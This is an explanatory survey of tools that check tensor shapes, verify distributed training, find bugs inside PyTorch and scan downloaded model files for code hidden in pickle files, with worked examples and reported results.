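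Pythia also warns about code that runs but probably does something unintended. Broadcasting, the rule by which libraries stretch a smaller tensor to match a larger one, can cause this. Suppose a program has three predictions in a tensor of shape (3, 1) and three correct values in a tensor of shape (3). Subtracting the correct values from the predictions gives a 3 by 3 table of every prediction minus every correct value, instead of three differences. If the correct values are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are perfect, the mean squared error should be 0, but the program computes 12/9, about 1.33. Predicting 2 every time gives a lower error of 6/9, about 0.67. Training on this error would therefore push the model towards ignoring its input and always predicting the average.

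Pythia also warns about a reshape that works only by luck. The program declares rows of 784 numbers, feeds in 36 rows, and reshapes the result into images of 24 by 24. TensorFlow returns 49 images, because 36 × 784 = 49 × 24 × 24. Pythia keeps two descriptions of the tensor, one with the actual batch size and one with the batch size left open. In the second, the reshape looks wrong because 784 is not a multiple of 576 (24 × 24).

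The test set consisted of the 14 shape bugs mentioned above, all from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, together with their repaired versions. Pythia found 11 of the 14 bugs, reporting seven as errors and four as warnings of the kind just described. It took about a quarter of a second per program. It raised one false alarm, which appeared in both the faulty and the repaired version of one program. Two of the three bugs it missed depended on the shape of data in an external file. Ariadne found none of the 14 and stopped with an exception on half of the programs.

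These are good results on small programs. Lagouvardos and colleagues left out 75 bugs from GitHub projects because those projects use many other libraries, and modelling all of those libraries would have been too much work for a research project. Pythia also covers only the first version of TensorFlow, which Google replaced in 2019 with an incompatible design.

PyTea does a similar job for PyTorch but uses a solver for the arithmetic. *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors* (2021) describes how PyTea translates the Python code into a simpler language, follows every path through it, and collects the conditions under which each path runs without a shape error. For the colour images, one condition would be 3 × 28 × 28 = 784. PyTea then passes the conditions to Z3, a program that determines whether logical and arithmetic formulas can hold. Z3 can handle unknown sizes, so PyTea can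 check whether the conditions hold for every possible input shape. But Z3's running time is hard to predict, and PyTea returns "don't know" when Z3 takes too long. Following every path also takes a lot of computation. According to Pock and colleagues, PyTea unrolls all loops and cannot handle a loop without a fixed limit.

### Writing shapes into types

Programmers keep track of tensor shapes by hand, usually in comments such as `# (B, T, C)`, which can go out of date because nothing checks them. Pyrefly, Meta's Python type checker, has an experimental feature that turns such comments into types. A talk on Pyrefly at the PyCon US 2026 Typing Summit presented three ideas behind the feature.

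The sizes in a type can be symbols or arithmetic on symbols. For example, a function's type can specify that it turns a tensor of shape (B, C) into one of shape (B, 4 × C) for every B and C. The programmer writes these types at the boundaries of functions and classes, and Pyrefly works out the shapes in between.

Pyrefly decides whether two sizes are equal by rewriting both into a standard form and checking whether the results match. For instance, (H − 1) × 2 + 2 becomes H × 2. Pyrefly doesn't use a solver or search for an unknown number that would make an equation true. This keeps checking predictable, but when the rewriting rules can't reduce two equal sizes to the same expression, Pyrefly treats them as different.

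A plain type is enough to describe a matrix product, which turns shapes (n, k) and (k, m) into (n, m). But many of PyTorch's thousands of operators change shapes in ways that depend on their arguments, so Pyrefly describes them with small functions in a restricted form of Python. For example, the function for `expand_dims` takes a list of sizes and a position, and returns the list with an extra 1 at that position. PyTorch's own compiler works similarly, using a "fake" version of each operator that computes shapes but no data.

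The main example in the talk is nanoGPT, a small language model that the researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote for teaching. Its attention block updates each token (a word or piece of a word) with information from other tokens. The input has shape (B, T, C), for B texts of T tokens with C numbers per token. H is the number of heads, which are parts of the block that run in parallel, and `//` is division that drops the remainder.

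| Step | Shape afterwards |
|---|---|
| Input | (B, T, C) |
| Compute queries, keys and values in one layer | (B, T, 3 × C) |
| Split the last dimension into three | three tensors of (B, T, C) |
| Divide each tensor among the heads | (B, H, T, C // H) |
| Multiply every query by every key | (B, H, T, T) |
| Use the results to weight the values | (B, H, T, C // H) |
| Join the heads again | (B, T, H × (C // H)) |

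The block should return a tensor of shape (B, T, C), so H × (C // H) has to equal C, which is true only if H divides C. With 768 numbers and 12 heads, each head gets 64, and 12 × 64 = 768. With 770 numbers, each head would still get 64, and two numbers would be missing. Pyrefly has no way to record that H divides C. Its reference page, *Shape Types*, recommends a comment that tells the checker to ignore the error, but that comment would also hide a real mistake on the same line.

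Lists that mix tensors of different shapes cause a different problem. For example, an image network might store the outputs of its stages in a list, with 64 channels in the first, 128 in the second and 256 in the third. Each element's type then depends on its position, which Python's type system cannot express for lists, so the shape information is lost when the tensors go into the list. The programmer can declare the shapes again when the tensors come out, but Pyrefly cannot check those declarations. It also accepts a tensor of unknown shape wherever a known shape is expected. A program that passes Pyrefly's checks may therefore still crash because of a shape error.

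Suwa and Igarashi (2026), in *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types*, check shapes using actual sizes instead of symbolic equations. They split a program into two stages. The first runs at compile time, checks that the sizes match, and generates code for the second, which does the tensor work for exactly those sizes. Suppose a program stacks matrices with m, k and m rows and multiplies the result by a matrix with k + 2m columns. In a language such as Idris, where types can contain sizes, the programmer may have to prove that m + k + m = k + 2m. In Suwa and Igarashi's approach, if k = 1 and m = 2, the first stage only checks that 5 = 5. They prove that the generated code contains no shape mismatch.

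Under this scheme the attention heads would be no problem, since 12 × (768 // 12) = 768 is plain arithmetic. However, a successful check covers only one configuration, and another choice of sizes needs another check. There is also little practical evidence so far. Suwa and Igarashi translated ten example programs by hand into Horsea, a language they created, and few machine-learning developers will leave Python for it.

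### Types or whole-program analysis?

Lagouvardos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shape checking does not belong in a type system. If a programmer writes a wrapper around a convolution, a type for it that holds for every caller would have to include the arithmetic for the output shape. For an image of height i, a filter of height k and a step of s, the output height is i/s with one padding option and (i − k + 1)/s with the other, both rounded up. They thought a typed library would either need a lot of help from programmers or lose some flexibility. Pythia avoids the problem by analyzing each call, where the numbers are usually known.

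Pock and colleagues tried to refute this argument but ended up agreeing with it. They translated PyTorch code into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs whose types can contain values. A single matrix product was easy to describe. But PyTorch also multiplies stacks of matrices, such as one of shape (3, 4, 2) by one of shape (3, 2, 5), and accepts any number of leading dimensions as long as they match. Lean then has to find the leading dimensions that the two shapes share, and its automatic proof methods are poor at this.

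Pyrefly is the best evidence against the argument made by Lagouvardos and colleagues, though it supports half of it, since its shape functions are small programs, which is roughly what they said the operators required. The two tools still differ in how they handle the programmer's own functions. Pyrefly checks each function once, against its declared type, so it can check a library that nobody has called yet. Pythia needs no declarations, but it needs the calling code, and it loses track of a shape wherever the program calls something it does not model.

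On balance, the 2020 prediction looks too pessimistic. Pyrefly's developers have converted a range of open-source models and say they rarely had to suppress an error. AI agents did most of this work, usually within two attempts, which weakens the objection that types demand too much of the programmer. Pyrefly's current overview page, *Tensor Shapes*, lists support for NumPy and JAX as well as PyTorch. However, the developers give no coverage figures, and no one seems to have tested Pyrefly and a whole-program analyser on the same bugs. Both kinds of tool also rely on the library following its own shape rules, which bugs inside a framework can break.

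### Splitting one run over many processors

A shape checker cannot distinguish between two tensors that have the same shape but hold different numbers. This limitation matters most when engineers divide a training run among many graphics processors (GPUs), as they must for any large language model. Large runs combine three ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, each GPU has a copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share the work of a single layer, and in pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold successive layers.

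The product of the row (2, 3) and a matrix with rows (1, 4) and (5, 2) is (2 × 1 + 3 × 5, 2 × 4 + 3 × 2) = (17, 14). To split the work between two devices, device 0 gets the number 2 and the first row of the matrix, and device 1 gets the number 3 and the second row. Device 0 computes (2, 8) and device 1 computes (15, 6). The devices must then add their results, an operation called AllReduce, after which both hold (17, 14).

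If the program leaves out the AllReduce, device 0 continues with (2, 8) and device 1 with (15, 6). Both have the right shape, so the next layer accepts them. Training then adjusts the weights to fit these incorrect values, and the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) may keep falling. The run still produces a model, but a worse one than it would have produced with the AllReduce.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports 79 bugs in the splitting logic of three training systems: 26 in Megatron-LM, 28 in DeepSpeed and 25 in nnScaler. Developers and users needed months of discussion to identify one of the Megatron-LM bugs, which scaled the loss incorrectly.

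Even a correctly split program gives slightly different results from the original, because computers round after each operation and the split program adds numbers in a different order. This makes it hard to find errors by running both versions and comparing the numbers. The original also can't be run at full size, because the model does not fit on one device. *TTrace* (2025) presents a tool that compares intermediate tensors with those of a trusted reference program and uses a mathematical bound on rounding error to decide which differences are suspicious. Watching the loss is no substitute, because a faulty program's loss can stay close to the correct curve for many training steps, as it does in one of the paper's examples.

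TrainVerify avoids rounding by computing with symbols. If the row contains x₁ and x₂, and the first column of the matrix contains w₁ and w₂, the original program computes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. With the AllReduce, the split program computes the same expression, so the two agree for every input. Without it, device 0 has only x₁w₁, and the solver Z3 can give a counterexample, such as x₁ = w₁ = 0 and x₂ = w₂ = 1, where the original program gives 1 and device 0 gives 0.

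The method also catches a sum over the wrong devices. Suppose four GPUs form two pairs, and each pair handles half of the batch. If a program adds the results across all four GPUs instead of within each pair, every GPU gets a tensor that has the right shape but includes results from the other half of the batch. The mistake is visible in the symbolic expression, which contains variables that do not belong there.

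A real training step has billions of variables, far too many for a solver, so the tool by Lu and colleagues divides the proof into short stages. It records how each tensor in the original computation corresponds to pieces in the split version, for example as the sum of two pieces or as one piece placed after another. It cuts both computations at these points and proves, for each stage, that the outputs match if the inputs do. Since the outputs of one stage are the inputs of the next, the proofs combine into a proof for the whole step.

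The tool also shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same formula applied to different numbers, so checking a few entries is enough. The smaller tensors must still be large enough to reveal any error in the split. For example, the dimension that a matrix product sums over must have a size of at least 2, or there would be nothing to add. Lu and colleagues prove that, for the operators they cover, equality on the small tensors implies equality on the full-size ones. Checking time therefore hardly depends on batch size or layer width, but it grows with the number of layers and devices.

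| Model | GPUs in the plan | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 512 | 0.2 hours |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| Llama 3, 405 billion | 8,192 | 8.0 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16 billion | 128 | 0.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 236 billion | 512 | 2.4 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 2,048 | 9.0 hours |

Nine hours on one large server is little compared with a training run that takes weeks on thousands of GPUs. nnScaler, a system that automatically works out how to split a model, generated these plans for models of the same design as Meta's and DeepSeek's. They are not the plans the two companies used for training, and the plan for the largest DeepSeek model only approximates the official one.

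Lu and colleagues also recreated 14 known bugs from the three systems, and TrainVerify found each one in under a minute. It also found new bugs in nnScaler. In one of these, some plans split a text into pieces without splitting the table of token positions to match, so the model would have treated every piece as the start of a text.

TrainVerify's proof assumes that the original, unsplit model is correct, and that the low-level code correctly carries out each operation and moves data between GPUs. It treats numbers as exact, so it cannot detect rounding problems. Someone has to rewrite each operator in symbolic form, which took 32 hours for 40 operators. nnScaler produces both versions that TrainVerify compares, so if nnScaler misreads the model's code, the same mistake could appear in both and TrainVerify would miss it. The tool does not directly apply to Megatron-LM, where programmers write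 the split by hand and there is no plan for it to read.

Several later systems check whether two computations are equivalent by rewriting both with known equalities until they match or no rules are left to apply. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) lists Entangle, Scalify and Aerify as examples and applies the idea to a different problem, comparing two versions of one model written for different frameworks. Its tool discovers the rewriting rules it needs during the check.

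*HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes a training system for Huawei's Ascend processors that tests for correctness but does not prove it. The system checks how tensors are laid out across devices, then runs one training step in both a checking mode and the normal mode and compares the gradients. The comparison is useful because a correct layout does not guarantee correct values. The paper also reports a correlation above 0.999997 between the system's losses and those of a baseline over 1,000 steps. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two loss curves that fall together correlate strongly, and the loss of a faulty run can stay close to the correct one.

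### Faults that show only during the run

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, was trained on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. Most of its layers were split among several GPUs, but each of these GPUs held a full copy of the small normalisation layers. The copies should have stayed identical, but a bug in DeepSpeed limited the size of these layers' gradients on the first GPU only, so the copies diverged. The loss looked normal, and nobody noticed the divergence for ten days.

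Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, reproduced the fault in a small language model. Merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7 per cent after 2,000 steps and by 4.7 per cent after 4,000. The fault was in the optimiser, the code that updates the weights. The published version of TrainVerify would probably have missed it, because TrainVerify replaces the optimiser with a simple update.

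Jiang and colleagues' own tool, TrainCheck, monitors training as it runs. It first records what happens in training programs known to work, such as official tutorials, and looks for rules that always hold in them. One such rule is that copies of a weight stay equal across GPUs. The tool also identifies when each rule applies, which for this one is only when the program has not split the weight. During a new run, it checks the rules at every step and reports any breach. In a reproduction of the BLOOM fault, it reported a breach one step after the faulty code first ran.

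Of 20 real silent faults, TrainCheck caught 18 within one training step. Methods that monitor loss and accuracy caught two, both in runs where the model had stopped learning entirely. PyTea and a related tool that infers shape rules automatically together caught one, in which a function received a whole batch of images and returned only the first. TrainCheck missed a miscalculated number of steps that ended a run too early and a fault that spoiled the saved copy of a model.

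Some of these faults could have been found without a run. In one, the programmer had forgotten the call that clears old gradients before each step, which a static checker could look for. Others were mistakes in library code that a sufficiently thorough analysis might find. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for testing models before training, classifies 15 of the 18 faults that Jiang and colleagues released as ones the tool cannot detect. Most were in the code around the model, such as the training loop or the communication between GPUs.

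TrainCheck's users have to sort relevant alarms from irrelevant ones. On programs without known bugs, the false-alarm rate was below 2 per cent when the tool had learned from five or six similar programs. This rate appears to be a share of the rules checked, and six programs can yield about 3,000 rules, so Jiang and colleagues cut the number to about 100. In one investigation, the tool reported 100 rule violations, and about half were irrelevant because the rules came from a very different kind of network. The other half led to the cause. The programmer had given the optimiser a list of weights and then wrapped the model in a way that replaced them, so the optimiser was updating weights that the model no longer used.

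TrainCheck's checks usually slow training by less than 2 per cent, but they interfere with PyTorch's compiler, which many projects use for speed. TrainCheck compares fingerprints of tensors instead of their values, so it can detect that two copies differ but not by how much. Jiang and colleagues tested it on at most eight GPUs, far fewer than in the runs where such faults do the most damage.

No analysis of the code can find faults in the machine that runs it. Jiang and colleagues traced 12 per cent of the 88 silent faults in a broader survey to hardware or its drivers. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026), a study of faulty GPUs at ByteDance, found that these GPUs often pass general stress tests and then compute wrong results on particular training data. Some worked correctly when new and developed the fault with age. ByteDance's engineers therefore replay the failed job with the same data to find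 the faulty GPU, and have dealt with 40 such incidents this way.

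## Finding bugs inside PyTorch

Shape checkers assume that PyTorch's own code is correct, which runs to millions of lines in several languages. According to PyTorch's documentation, the library has more than 3,500 built-in operators, including variants.

### From a line of Python to the processor

A programmer who writes `torch.logaddexp(x, y)`, which computes log(eˣ + eʸ) for each pair of entries, sets off a chain that can include more than 20 C++ function calls. Red Hat's *PyTorch Call Stack Deep Dive* (2026) follows the main steps:

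1. A C++ function checks the types of the arguments and converts the Python objects into C++ ones.
2. The dispatcher chooses which code to run, depending on where the tensors are stored, their number format and their layout.
3. If training needs gradients, a wrapper records the operation for later and calls the dispatcher again.
4. A kernel, which is a routine written for one type of processor, does the arithmetic.

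Much of the code that connects these steps is not in the repository, because PyTorch's build system generates it from a central list of operators. *How Does the Dispatcher Work?* (Orenstein, 2026) explains that the dispatcher chooses a kernel while the program runs, using labels attached to each tensor. The Python line alone therefore does not show which kernel will run.

*Rise From The Ashes* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a bug that involves both Python and C++ code. The operator EmbeddingBag looks up a vector for each number in a list and combines the vectors in groups, or bags. With the input (4, 7, 2, 9) and the offsets (0, 2), the bags are (4, 7) and (2, 9). The Python interface requires one-dimensional offsets whenever the input is one-dimensional. The C++ code worked for every input this rule allows but did not check the rule, so a program that called the C++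 operator directly could crash without an error message. Neither a Python analyser nor a C++ analyser has access to both the rule and the code that relies on it.

*A Multilanguage Static Analysis of Python Programs with Native C Extensions*, by Monat, Ouadjaout and Miné, describes an analyser that uses abstract interpretation to follow a program from Python into C and back. In one example, a Python program adds 2ᵖ − 1 to a 32-bit counter written in C, then adds 1, so the counter should hold 2ᵖ. Python integers can grow without limit, but the counter cannot. If p is 31, it overflows to −2,147,483,648 with no error message, and for larger p the conversion to C fails. The analyser detects both faults and proves the program safe when p is at most 30. However, the largest libraries it handled had 5,800 lines and took up to five minutes to analyse. PyTorch is about 650 times as large, and much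 of it is in C++ and CUDA (NVIDIA's language for GPU code), which the analyser does not cover.

### Six bugs out of 410

General-purpose tools can at least process code on this scale. In *Automatic Static Bug Detection for Machine Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested five of them on 410 bugs that developers had already fixed in PyTorch, TensorFlow, MXNet and mlpack. They ran each tool on the code from before the fix, then checked by hand whether any warning described the bug.

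The tools found 6 of the 410 bugs, or about 1.5 per cent, though the abstract gives the figure as 0.01 per cent. One passage gives the number found as 4, but the paper's list of detections contains 6 different bugs. Shiri Harzevili and colleagues cite an earlier study of 27 conventional projects in which such tools found between 20 and 53 per cent of the bugs.

All six detections came from Flawfinder and RATS, which search the text of the code for the names of risky C functions. The three tools that analyse the code's structure, Cppcheck, Infer and the Clang Static Analyzer, detected none of the bugs. At least one of the six detections seems to have been a coincidence. TensorFlow's developers had fixed an overflow by giving each thread a larger stack, the memory that holds its function calls. Flawfinder had flagged the same line because it contains `StrCat`, the name of an unsafe Windows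 function for joining strings. TensorFlow's function of that name is safe, and the warning was unrelated to the stack size.

The tools missed most of these bugs because they lacked information about these particular libraries. One TensorFlow function allocated memory for a PNG image and then ran a check, `OP_REQUIRES`. If the image was malformed, the check made the function return before it freed the memory. Cppcheck missed this leak because its built-in list did not include TensorFlow's function for freeing the memory, and because it barely tracks the order in which lines can run.

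### A record of what each layer assumes

Language models learn many of these conventions from their training data. An early tool, TensorGuard, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to judge individual changes to PyTorch and TensorFlow. *Checker Bug Detection and Repair in Deep Learning Libraries* (Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 227 changes, 92 of which involved a missing or incorrect check. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, TensorGuard found 95 per cent of the faulty changes, but only 40 per cent of its warnings were correct. Flagging every change would have done about as well, since 41 per cent were faulty. With a simpler prompt, it found 71 per cent of the faulty changes, and 62 per cent of its warnings were correct.

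PHOENIX, which Yang and colleagues presented in July 2026, searches the whole code base instead of individual changes. It uses a newer model, GPT-5.4, and works in four steps:

1. The model summarises known kinds of bug. The material consists of 40 past bug fixes in PyTorch and 16 entries from a public list of common software weaknesses, such as reading outside an array. The model makes each fix more general and each weakness more specific to tensors.
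2. For each summary, the model names one function or other symbol to look up, and PHOENIX retrieves the matching code. If three attempts find nothing, it drops the item.
3. The model turns the retrieved code into a record of how information about a tensor passes from one place to another.
4. The model reads the record and reports either a bug or no bug.

PHOENIX goes through each of the 56 items ten times, because the model's answers vary.

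One of the bugs it found was in AvgPool3d, an operator that shrinks three-dimensional data, such as medical scans, by averaging small blocks. A separate routine, which passes gradients back through the operator during training, left out the depth when calculating where each sample in a batch starts in memory. In the memory layout concerned, PyTorch stores the samples one after another, and each takes up depth × height × width × channels numbers. If the output has depth 4, height 8, width 8 and 16 channels, sample n should start at position 4,096n, but the routine used 1,024n.

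For sample 0 both formulas give 0, so a test with one scan would pass. For sample 1, the routine starts at position 1,024, in the middle of sample 0. It never reads outside the tensor and its result has the right shape, so nothing crashes, but the model trains on gradients that belong partly to the wrong scan.

A simplified record for this bug would look like this:

| Part of the record | Content |
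|---|---|
| Source | shape of the output gradient, in C++ |
| Destination | starting position of sample n, in C++ |
| Kind of transfer | metadata |
| Properties | shape (N, D, H, W, C), channels last; start = n × H × W × C |
| Code | the routine that PHOENIX retrieved |

The model has to detect that D appears in the shape but not in the starting position. Yang and colleagues' patch adds the missing factor.

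### How good are the results?

Yang and colleagues ran PHOENIX on PyTorch and compared it with Bandit, a security checker for Python, and the Clang Static Analyzer, which covers C++ and CUDA. They also ran PHOENIX with parts removed.

| Tool | Alarms | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHOENIX | 36 | 31 | 5 |
| Bandit | 172 | 1 | 171 |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 218 | 0 | 218 |
| PHOENIX without retrieved code | 43 | 17 | 26 |
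| PHOENIX without past fixes | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| PHOENIX without the weakness list | 11 | 8 | 3 |

PyTorch's maintainers confirmed 26 of the 31 bugs and merged 20 patches. Yang and colleagues judged the other five to be real, but the maintainers did not confirm them. If only confirmed bugs count, 72 per cent of the alarms were correct instead of 86 per cent, which is still very good for a code base of this size.

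Without retrieval, 60 per cent of the alarms were false, because the model wrote records about code that does not exist. The last two rows of the table add up to PHOENIX's totals, which suggests that the two sources of bug knowledge worked independently. PHOENIX found 23 of the bugs using the 16 general weaknesses, but only 8 using the 40 fixes from PyTorch's history.

The comparison with the other two analysers is less impressive than it looks, because neither checks for wrong assumptions about tensors. Bandit checks for security mistakes, such as shell commands built from untrusted text, and the Clang Static Analyzer checks for general programming errors. A more informative test would be to give the same language model the same retrieved code without the record. Yang and colleagues did not try this, so it is unclear how much the record contributes.

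Their published examples don't settle the matter, since a careful reader could find all three bugs without looking at any Python. The first is the AvgPool3d bug. The second is a missing pair of brackets in code that lets GPUs signal each other through shared memory. A buffer of 2,048 bytes, with 4 bytes per entry and 8 processes, has room for 2,048 / (4 × 8) = 64 channels. The code computed 2,048 / 4 × 8 = 4,096, so its bounds check would have accepted channel numbers far past the end of the buffer. The third bug is that the code referred to the first message in an error buffer before checking that there was one.

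Tests of a related tool suggest that an ordinary coding agent might do about as well. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents InfraScope, which starts from a known vulnerability in one AI project and searches other projects for the same fault. On 20 projects it produced 31 reports, 24 of them correct. One flaw it found lets a user-supplied file path reach unsafe model-loading code through a shell command, a link that an analysis of function calls would miss. Anthropic's Claude Code, given the same known vulnerabilities, found slightly more real flaws, but a larger share of its reports were wrong and it used over seven times as many tokens.

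### What PHOENIX misses

Nobody knows how many bugs remain in PyTorch, so the share that PHOENIX finds is unknown. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) argues that, in general, detectors built on known bug patterns do not fully capture the semantic flaws that cause many vulnerabilities.

Yang and colleagues compared PHOENIX with two fuzzers, TitanFuzz and WhiteFox, which use a language model to write test programs. They gave the fuzzers GPT-5.4 as well. The fuzzers together found 20 bugs, and PHOENIX found 31, with only one bug in common. The small overlap makes sense because a fuzzer has to run the faulty code and cause a failure it can recognise, such as a crash. PHOENIX analyses code without running it, so it can also examine code for hardware the tester does not own.

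However, TitanFuzz and WhiteFox date from 2023 and 2024, and newer fuzzers are better at finding silent faults. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes TransFuzz, which adapts past bug reports to similar functions. A language model writes each test along with a check for the correct result. For example, one PyTorch function that reports whether an NVIDIA GPU supports a certain number format raised an error on machines without a GPU instead of returning "False", so TransFuzz tested the equivalent function for Intel hardware.

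It found 31 silent bugs and 25 crashes in PyTorch, and 23 crashes in TensorFlow and Huawei's MindSpore. Comparing CPU and GPU results, the usual way to look for wrong outputs, would have missed 96 per cent of the silent bugs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) reports another 23 silent bugs in the part of PyTorch that translates models into faster code, all confirmed by PyTorch's developers. A fuzzer also produces a program that reproduces the bug, while someone has to check PHOENIX's explanation.

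### Letting a solver check the model

PHOENIX cannot prove that a function has no bugs, because the model may overlook one. *KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the final decision to a verifier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first annotates a CUDA kernel with statements such as the range of an index or which thread may write to which part of memory. The verifier then uses the solver Z3 to check whether these statements hold and whether they rule out memory errors and conflicts between threads.

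If the model makes a mistake about how the kernel works, the proof normally fails. But if the model writes a precondition (a condition the calling code must guarantee) that is too strict, the proof can succeed without covering every input the kernel will receive.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested KernelArmor on 740 programs with 1,370 kernels, most of them generated by AI for a benchmark that replaces PyTorch operators with custom code. It proved 11.4 per cent of the programs safe, reported potential bugs in 78.6 per cent and was inconclusive for the rest. Over half of the potential bugs were integer overflows. One pooling kernel, for instance, multiplied an image's position in the batch by the number of channels using 32-bit arithmetic before converting the result to 64 bits. For image 65,536 and 32,768 channels, the product is 2³¹, one more than the largest signed 32-bit integer.

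Few users will trigger this bug, since a batch that large would take up more than 8 gigabytes even if every image were a single pixel. But the calling code accepts a batch that the kernel cannot handle, which is the same kind of mismatch as in EmbeddingBag. Avoiding these faults also seems to slow kernels very little. When a coding agent had to get each kernel past KernelArmor before keeping it, all 77 runs ended with a proved kernel, compared with 12 of 77 without this requirement. The kernels produced under the requirement were 99 per cent as fast as those produced without it.

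KernelArmor proves that memory accesses are safe, not that results are correct. The faulty AvgPool3d routine would probably pass such a check, because its misplaced reads all stay inside the tensor.

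## Checking downloaded model files for hidden code

A model file from the internet can contain code that someone put there deliberately, unlike the bugs in PyTorch, which are accidents. Most developers download trained networks instead of training their own, usually from Hugging Face, a site that hosts over two million models. Loading a file takes a line or two of Python, and for many files this runs a small program that came with the model.

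### A file format that calls functions

PyTorch saves models in Python's pickle format by default. A pickle file can store almost any Python object, because it contains instructions for rebuilding the object and the loader carries them out in order. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, give the example of a small library that reads a model's weights from a separate file. Simplified, a model saved with this library consists of four instructions:

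1. Create an empty object of the class `Model`.
2. Import the function `read_weights_to_tensor`.
3. Call it with the name of the weights file.
4. Store the result in the model and stop.

The file contains only the function's name, and the function's code comes from the library on the user's machine, as the documentation of Python's *pickle* module explains. An author therefore can't define a new function in the file, but this restriction is weak because Python comes with functions that run system commands. A malicious file can follow the same pattern but name one of these functions in the second step, and the malicious code runs before the user has done anything with the model. According to Kellas and colleagues, malicious models on Hugging Face have stolen passwords and given outsiders remote control of the machine.

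A pickle has no loops or branches, so a scanner can list its instructions without running them. It is harder to decide which of the functions the pickle calls are dangerous, because they are ordinary Python code and can do anything.

### Formats that hold only numbers

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed to replace pickle, has no instruction for calling a function. According to its documentation on Docs.rs, a file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header and then the raw numbers. The header lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position. For example, a tensor of shape (1, 16, 256) in a 16-bit format has 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, or 8,192 bytes in total. The loader only has to copy these bytes into memory, so loading the file does not run code, though someone may still have corrupted the network through its training data.

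The loader still has to be correct. Trail of Bits (2023), a security company, audited an early version of safetensors and found that the library did not check tensor positions against the size of the data. Similar validation bugs have been found in PyTorch. The tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors could also run hidden code, presumably because it had to load the pickle first.

Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories, the folders in which people publish models. All were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3 per cent) contained pickle files, 9,544 in total. The most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues had found pickle files in 44.9 per cent of popular repositories in March 2025, but they included repositories of any age.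 The gap suggests that new models use pickle less, but it doesn't measure how fast the format is disappearing.

### Forbidden names and permitted names

The simplest scanners look for names on a list of forbidden functions. Such a scanner would accept a file containing the harmless function `read_weights_to_tensor`, because that name is not on the list, but it would also accept a harmful function that nobody had thought to list. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete list would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. When Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, a scanner of this type, on 84 malicious files, it missed nine. Five of those called functions not on its list.

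A list of permitted functions causes the opposite error. `read_weights_to_tensor` is not on that list either, so the loader rejects a harmless model. PyTorch's own loader has worked this way by default since version 2.6. It allows only what it needs to rebuild plain tensors and a few simple types, as PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickles and found that 15.4 per cent contained at least one model that this loader would reject.

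A user whose model is rejected can add the missing functions to the list or turn the restriction off. PyTorch's error message explains both options and warns against using either unless the file comes from a trusted source. Some libraries make this choice for their users. For example, the text-analysis library flair turns the restriction off because its models need functions outside the list. An overly strict list can therefore leave users without protection.

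The obvious remedy is a longer list of permitted functions. Trail of Bits built one for its scanner, Fickling, from the harmless functions in 3,000 popular model files. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99 per cent of the clean ones. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5 per cent of good models, but they were apparently using its default list, which permits little beyond Python's basic types, instead of the longer list for machine learning. The clean files in the company's test came from Hugging Face, as did the files used to build the list, so the 99 per cent figure may be too high for less common models.

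### Deriving the list from the library's source code

PickleBall, the tool by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate list for each library. A good model file should contain only what the loader needs to rebuild an object of the library's model class. The program that trained and saved the model is usually unavailable, but the library's public source code defines which parts such an object can have.

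The analysis starts with the model class and works through a queue of classes:

1. If the class has its own rebuilding method, called `__reduce__`, PickleBall finds the function that this method names. It permits the file to import and call that function, then adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
2. Otherwise, PickleBall permits the file to import the class itself, and adds its subclasses and the types of its attributes to the queue.
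3. It repeats this until the queue is empty. No class enters the queue twice, so the process always ends.

In the small library above, `Model` has no rebuilding method, so PickleBall permits the class and queues `Tensor`, the type of its only attribute. `Tensor` has a rebuilding method, which names `read_weights_to_tensor`. The function's argument is a file name, which is plain text, so it adds nothing to the policy. The finished policy lets the file import `Model` and `read_weights_to_tensor` but call only the function. PickleBall accepts this function because the library needs it, whereas a forbidden list would have accepted it only because it was not listed.

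PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader with one that enforces the policy. If the file calls a function the policy does not allow, loading stops with an error. If it only imports something outside the policy, the loader substitutes an empty placeholder, which raises an error if anything tries to use it. The placeholders help harmless models load, because many contain details of their training that are never used afterwards. Generating a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it slowed loading by about 2 per cent.

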